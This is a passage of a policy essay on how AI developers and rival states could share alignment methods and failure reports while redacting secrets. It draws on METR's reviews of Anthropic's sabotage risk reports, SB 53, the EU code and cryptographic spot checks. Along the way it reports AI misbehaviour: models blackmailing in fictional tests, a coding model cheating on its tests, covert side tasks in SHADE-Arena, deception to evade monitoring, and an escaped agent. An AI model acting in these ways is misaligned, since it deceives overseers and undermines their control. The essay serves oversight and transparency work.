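Ullman's sources also had no confidence that anyone knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk. Any such arrangement would face this problem. Written questions and answers would prevent it, but engineers would lose the chance to explain what they meant.

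### Pooling reports from several developers

Several developers can also report a failure together, so that readers don't know whose model it occurred in. An invented example shows how much this protects each of them. Suppose there are four developers, A, B, C and D, and a rival thinks that each has an independent 20% chance of having seen a certain failure. The probability that none of them has seen it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the four then announce truthfully that "at least one of us saw it", the rival's estimate for A becomes

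P(A saw it | at least one did) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 34%.

A report that named A would raise it to 100%.

The protection weakens if the rival knows anything else about the members.

| What the rival knows besides the announcement | Its estimate for A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| B did not see the failure | 41% |
| Neither B nor C saw it | 56% |
| None of B, C and D saw it | 100% |
| B did see it | 20% |

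A rival in the pool always has some of this knowledge, because it knows its own record. If B is a Chinese developer that hasn't seen the failure, it can immediately infer from the announcement that each of the three others has a 41% chance of having seen it.

Repeated statements can reveal more. Suppose A also belongs to a second pool, with three developers outside the first, and that pool also announces that at least one member saw the failure. The rival's estimate for A rises to 51%, because only A could account for both announcements by itself. A third pool of the same kind would raise it to 68%. Changes in membership are worse. If a pool of A, B and C says that no member has seen the failure, then says that at least one has as soon as D joins, everyone knows it was D. A pool can reduce these risks by fixing its membership, reporting on set dates and refusing follow-up questions.

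An average can also reveal an individual developer's figure. If four developers publish an average failure rate of 10%, any three of them can combine their own rates to work out the fourth. For example, if three have rates of 4%, 6% and 10%, the fourth developer's rate must be 20%.

Pooling protects less when the rival didn't expect the failure. If the rival had thought there was only a 2% chance that each of the four developers had seen it, the announcement would raise that estimate to 26%. This is lower than in the first example, but the rival now has a reason to investigate four companies it hadn't suspected. With a pool of ten developers, the estimate for each would rise to only about 11%.

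The calculations also assume that the failures are independent. Developers train their models in similar ways, so if one has seen a failure, the others are more likely to have seen it too. In the extreme case, either all four have seen it or none has, and "at least one of us" then means all of them. But readers learn little about any one developer from a failure that all of them share.

From the announcement alone, the recipient learns that the failure is real but not how to repair it. The developers could add a repair that one of them had demonstrated on an open-weight model. They would still leave out which kinds of training the repair works with, because that would point to particular members. Someone also has to collect the confidential reports, and will learn everything the pool is meant to hide.

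### One published method, before and after

Anthropic's work on teaching Claude to behave ethically contains a method simple enough to use as an example. In paraphrase, the published account is roughly this:

> Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did seriously unethical things to achieve their goals in fictional tests, so it decided to improve its safety training. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for users facing ethical dilemmas. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the tests as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. Anthropic has used its new methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

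A heavily sanitized version might be:

> A model acting on its own may do seriously unethical things to achieve its goal. Developers can make this rarer by training it on conversations in which a capable, well-behaved model advises users facing ethical dilemmas. This can work as well as training on scenarios that resemble the tests, with less than a tenth of the data.

The second version names no developer, model or date, so a reader can't work out how long Anthropic used the method before publishing it. It also omits that the failure occurred in a product, and it replaces two exact quantities of data with a rough ratio. But it still reveals that someone had trained a model on scenarios resembling the tests and then found a better method. If it appeared with a description of the blackmail scenario, readers would guess that it came from Anthropic, which had published that test.

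Some of the cuts do more harm than good. Engineers who know that 3 million tokens are enough can see that the method is cheap to try, but they can't estimate its cost from "less than a tenth" of an unknown amount. They can also use the statement about production models as evidence that a company was willing to sell a model trained this way. Removing the failure from the account protects little, because Anthropic had already released the Claude 4 models and anyone with access could test them.

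A better version would restore the amount of data as "a few million tokens" and say that a developer has used the method in a commercial model. It would leave out which model wrote the advice and which product first used the method, because the recipient doesn't need these details and a rival could not easily learn them from outside. Ideally it would add a result from an open-weight model, so that the recipient could repeat the experiment. The developer would first have to find an open-weight model that misbehaves in the right way and run the experiment on it.

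## Who decides what is withheld, and who checks

A developer usually decides what to cut from its own documents, because it knows best what a rival could use. But it may also want to cut a passage that would embarrass it, worry its customers or help someone sue it, and readers can't tell from the gap why something was cut. Suppose the developer of the coding model that cheats on its tests finds that the repair doesn't work on its next model. Publishing this would reveal something about the next model, so the developer has a legitimate reason to leave it out. But anyone who adopts the repair without knowing about the failure will trust their own model too much.

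Someone has to read the complete version to check what the developer cut, and that person should have nothing to lose if the developer looks bad. METR, an American nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, has done this for Anthropic and published accounts of its procedure.

### One company's cuts

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) covers the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A team inside Anthropic and a team from METR each reviewed the report, and both had evidence that the published version left out.

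According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the text before and after redaction and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts under four criteria:

- scope: what kind of material Anthropic cut, and how much
- justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- balance: whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
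- materiality: whether any of the cuts mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The cuts removed technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next and how its internal research was going. METR agreed that competitors would plausibly benefit from these details. But it thought readers needed to know more about the information Anthropic had used to rule out a dramatic difference in capability between Claude Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic had cut this information, and METR's own conclusions relied on it. At METR's suggestion, the final version included a statement that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in effective computing power that went into Opus 4, but not the estimate itself. Readers could then tell what kind of evidence existed and that an outsider had examined it.

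METR used the same criteria in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five cuts, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would also have added "operational security" to the label on the fifth. Readers of the public version could not have found these small errors.

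METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it also thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little harm. So Anthropic cut slightly more than it needed to, even though it knew an outsider would read the original.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review, though METR could tell readers about any removals. During this pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR reported only one change, the rewording of a minor criticism to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The published review still says that these changes were plausibly too big for anyone to draw strong conclusions about Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.5's behaviour. A rival could infer from this that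 Opus 4.6 may have been more than a minor update, so reviewers have to consider what their own verdicts disclose.

A company's veto over a review does less harm if people know that the review is under way, because they will notice if it is never published. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details from a review but not block its publication.

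### What a check of the cuts can miss

A reviewer who checks only the marked cuts won't find information that the developer never put in the document. Anthropic gave METR some information in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether it belonged in the public report. Some of it became public only through METR's review. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and staff had given those a basic check by hand. Anthropic also said that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems.

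A developer can also mislead readers with an inaccurate summary. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees surveyed believed that Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of them had at first called this likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in its system card, so a careful reader could have compared them with the summary. In a review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. METR agreed with that report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

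Developers may also revise a document once a reviewer has criticised it. After Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the report and recommends the earlier review, which covers the version METR first received.

### Four companies at once

METR used a different procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR prepared a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but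 had no right to approve the report.

The public report states that, except where it notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This reassures readers without revealing which company cut what. But METR decided which cuts were important, and it acknowledges that this was subjective. The companies removed a number of interesting details that METR did not consider important enough to mention.

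A company could also withdraw from the exercise without public notice before approving the release of its information. Readers know that four companies took part, but they can't tell whether a fifth dropped out after reading its private report. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is. An unannounced withdrawal is worse than Anthropic's veto in March, because people would have noticed the veto.

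According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organization does not accept payment for risk assessments, although companies provide it with access and tokens. METR says that needing their cooperation influenced how it designed the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. Any reviewer will face similar pressure if developers can refuse to work with it.

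### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now govern what developers cut from some safety documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

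| | SB 53, as signed | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer may cut from the public version | Whatever it must cut to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey federal or state law | Sensitive commercial information, and anything that would undermine safety or security measures |
| What it must explain to the public | The character of the cut and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | Nothing specific |
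| Who receives the complete version | Nobody automatically | The EU's AI Office, apart from any cuts that national security laws require |
| How long it must keep records | Five years for the uncut text | Ten years after the model goes on the market for technical documentation, and at least five for incident records |

California's rule lets the public know that something is missing, but no official has to look at it. Under the European code, officials see what is missing, but the public may not know that the developer cut anything. A law could require developers both to tell the public about cuts and to show officials what was cut. Until one does, California's rule is better at discouraging needless cuts, since a journalist or researcher might question them, and the European code is better at catching a cut that hides a serious problem.

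SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. These employees may know exactly what the company has withheld. METR used a similar check in 2025, when it asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report or the work behind the report.

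Developers may find it hard to decide how much they are allowed to cut when a document includes another company's secrets. Andrea Martinez points out that they may breach a confidentiality agreement if they cut too little, but may also face a penalty under SB 53 for cutting too much.

Neither set of rules would reliably cover a paper on an alignment method. SB 53's rules on redaction apply to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, so a company that volunteers a paper can leave things out without saying so. The European code comes closer because the report on each model must describe its safety measures and their limitations. The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office would therefore hold much of what a rival wants to know about training, capability and schedule, and a single theft could expose all of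 it.

California may also learn about a failure before the developer publishes any method. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so a report of deception would indicate that it arose without such a test. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming companies. Rivals may still be able to guess which company had an incident, because so few develop the most advanced models.

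### What carries over to two rival states

Two rival governments could adopt some of these rules without exchanging technical information. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that talks on non-technical subjects, such as risk-management frameworks and the thresholds at which a model's behaviour becomes alarming, are less likely to help Chinese AI development. An agreement on what may be withheld would also be non-technical.

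Materiality is the criterion of METR's four that best applies here. A reviewer would ask whether the developer has cut anything that would change a competent engineer's decision to use the method. For example, if a result showed that the repair fails on larger models, the developer would have to disclose it, at least in general terms. Balance is harder to judge, because METR weighed Anthropic's interests against those of a public that Anthropic also belongs to. An American developer and a Chinese recipient share no such public, and their governments would probably disagree about how much secrecy is legitimate.

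Marking each cut is also riskier between rivals, because a foreign intelligence service could use a footnote about intellectual property to identify which part of the work is worth stealing. A developer could instead state once that it has made cuts and that none of them affects whether the method works, much as METR did for the four companies. But the recipient would need a reason to believe the statement. A Chinese company can't easily sue an American one over a misleading paper, and neither government is likely to let the other inspect its developers' records.

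Recipients can test an alignment method on an open-weight model, but they can't easily find out whether it works on the sender's largest model or has side effects that appear only at that size.

### Government review and summaries for wider release

The developer's government could review a paper before it goes abroad. In a classification review, officials compare a draft with a guide to what is secret, then clear it, cut it or block it. The developer and its government see the full version. American classification rules mainly cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, so most company research on alignment falls outside them. Reviewing that research would require another legal basis or the developer's consent.

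Officials who review a paper this way are looking for secrets that would help the recipient. They have no duty to check that the method still works after their cuts, and they may cut too much because a leak would get them into more trouble than an unhelpful paper would. They can also hide things that embarrass the government. Such a review gives the recipient no assurance, so it has to rely on its own tests. Under the European code, a company may already withhold from the AI Office whatever its own country's national security laws forbid it to share.

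Alternatively, the sender could write a separate summary for wider release. Intelligence agencies do this when they put a less sensitive version of a report below a marked line, so they can pass on that part alone. People cleared for the full report see both versions. A separate summary is safer than deleting passages one at a time, because the author can write it around what the recipient needs and leave no visible gaps.

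But the claims in the summary may differ slightly from those in the full report, as they did in Anthropic's account of its employee survey. Someone who has read both could check every claim in the summary. The sender could then give the summary to engineers who haven't seen the full report and ask them to make the method work on an open-weight model. If they fail, the summary leaves out too much. If they succeed, the sender can publish the model and their results so that the recipient can reproduce them.

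### A reviewer both sides accept

A reviewer both sides trust could read the full version and tell the recipient whether the cuts are fair. The recipient would learn things it can't test, such as whether the method worked on the developer's flagship model, but would have to take the reviewer's word for them.

Such a reviewer would be hard to find. METR is an American organisation that depends on American companies for access, so a Chinese recipient would have little reason to trust its verdict. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that trust is low on both sides and that Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The two governments could each appoint half of a panel, or choose experts from a third country, but the developer would still risk a panel member passing its secrets to the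 rival.

To reduce this danger, the developer could have the panel read the documents on the developer's premises, without copying anything, and report only yes or no on each of the four criteria. The panel's official answer would then convey at most four bits of information. METR's reviews revealed far more, but they were more useful because readers could see why METR agreed or disagreed. Panel members can still remember what they read, so the limit on the official answer works only if they keep the rest confidential.

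Who pays the panel also matters. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an article about the US–China channel for AI incidents, Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry body or a government agency should select and pay the auditors of American AI companies. That would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. A panel serving two states would need funding from both that neither could cut off after an unwelcome verdict.

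Each state would probably also demand a veto over the panel's findings. The veto would do the least damage if the panel announced each review when it began, because a recipient that never received the result would then know that someone had blocked it, though not whether the reason was a bad verdict or a sensitive detail. If a state could instead secretly soften the wording, the recipient could not rely even on favourable reviews.

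### Proof of a claim without its evidence

Cryptography might allow a developer to prove some claims about a method without showing anyone else the full version. The simplest tool is a commitment, in which the developer runs a file, such as a set of test results, through a public function that produces a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprint to the recipient. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file, or make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the developer later shows the file to a reviewer, the reviewer can use the fingerprint to confirm that the file hasn't changed. Before computing the fingerprint, the developer should add a long random string to the file, because otherwise a rival could guess a short secret, such as a model's codename, by computing the fingerprint of every likely name.

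A commitment also makes spot checks possible. Suppose a developer says that its coding model cheated in only 1% of 1,000 test runs, and gives the recipient a fingerprint of each run's record and label ("honest" or "cheating"). The recipient then chooses some runs at random, and the developer has to reveal those records. If the developer has mislabelled 50 runs, a sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The chance is only about 23% with a sample of five, the minimum that the European code requires companies to send the AI Office from each relevant test.

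The records the developer reveals may show what its model can do. To avoid this, the recipient could choose the runs and a trusted reviewer could read their records. The reviewer would see 60 records instead of the whole project, and the developer couldn't choose which ones.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it convinces the recipient that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In one simple kind, the recipient sends a series of random challenges. A developer with a true claim can answer them all, while one with a false claim has at most an even chance of getting past each. After 20 challenges a false claim survives with a probability of

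(1/2)²⁰,

or about one in a million. In principle, a developer could use such a proof to show that a model with a certain fingerprint cheated in fewer than 1% of runs on a certain set of tests, without disclosing the model's parameters or its answers.

Proving that a model produced a given output is still mostly impractical for the largest models, because it takes far more computing than producing the output. A proof also covers only what a program can calculate. If people decided which runs counted as cheating, a proof can show that the developer added up their decisions correctly, but not that the decisions were right.

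A more basic problem is that the proof covers the files the developer committed to, which may not be the ones that matter. To show that a repair works, the developer would commit to one model from before the repair and another from after it, and prove that the second cheats less. The developer could make the repair look impressive by deliberately training the first model to cheat. The recipient also can't tell from the proof whether customers use the repaired model. Someone would have to check this at the developer's data centre, so inspectors would still be needed.

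The proof still reveals the claim being proved, so the developer would give away less by proving a relative improvement than by proving exact rates. However strong the proof is, the recipient can't use the method without a description of it.

### What governments don't yet receive

Some of these arrangements require a government to know what its own developers have found. Lee and Hedlin argued in October 2026 that American and Chinese developers weren't providing the information that a channel for AI incidents would need.

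They say no federal law or rule in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would change this have stalled in Congress. The accord that several companies signed at the White House in September neither requires them to report to regulators nor sets deadlines for reporting. The government also has limited means to check what companies tell it. The main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

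The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin write that several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and some lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records.

In the US, an executive order sets up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on the risks of their models, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Lee and Hedlin want the White House to publish this framework and make it binding. California can also pass the incident reports it receives to the federal government, though SB 53 doesn't require it to. But for now, an American company that has signed the European code has promised EU officials a fuller report on its models than any federal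 law specifically requires it to give the US government.

Lee and Hedlin's argument applies more to incidents than to alignment methods. A government can't warn a rival about an escaped agent unless the developer reports the escape, but a developer can publish a method without involving any government. In that case, officials probably won't have compared the published version with the uncut original. A government that wanted to vouch for the method, or to tell a rival that the cuts were harmless, would first have to obtain the complete account and find people able to judge it.
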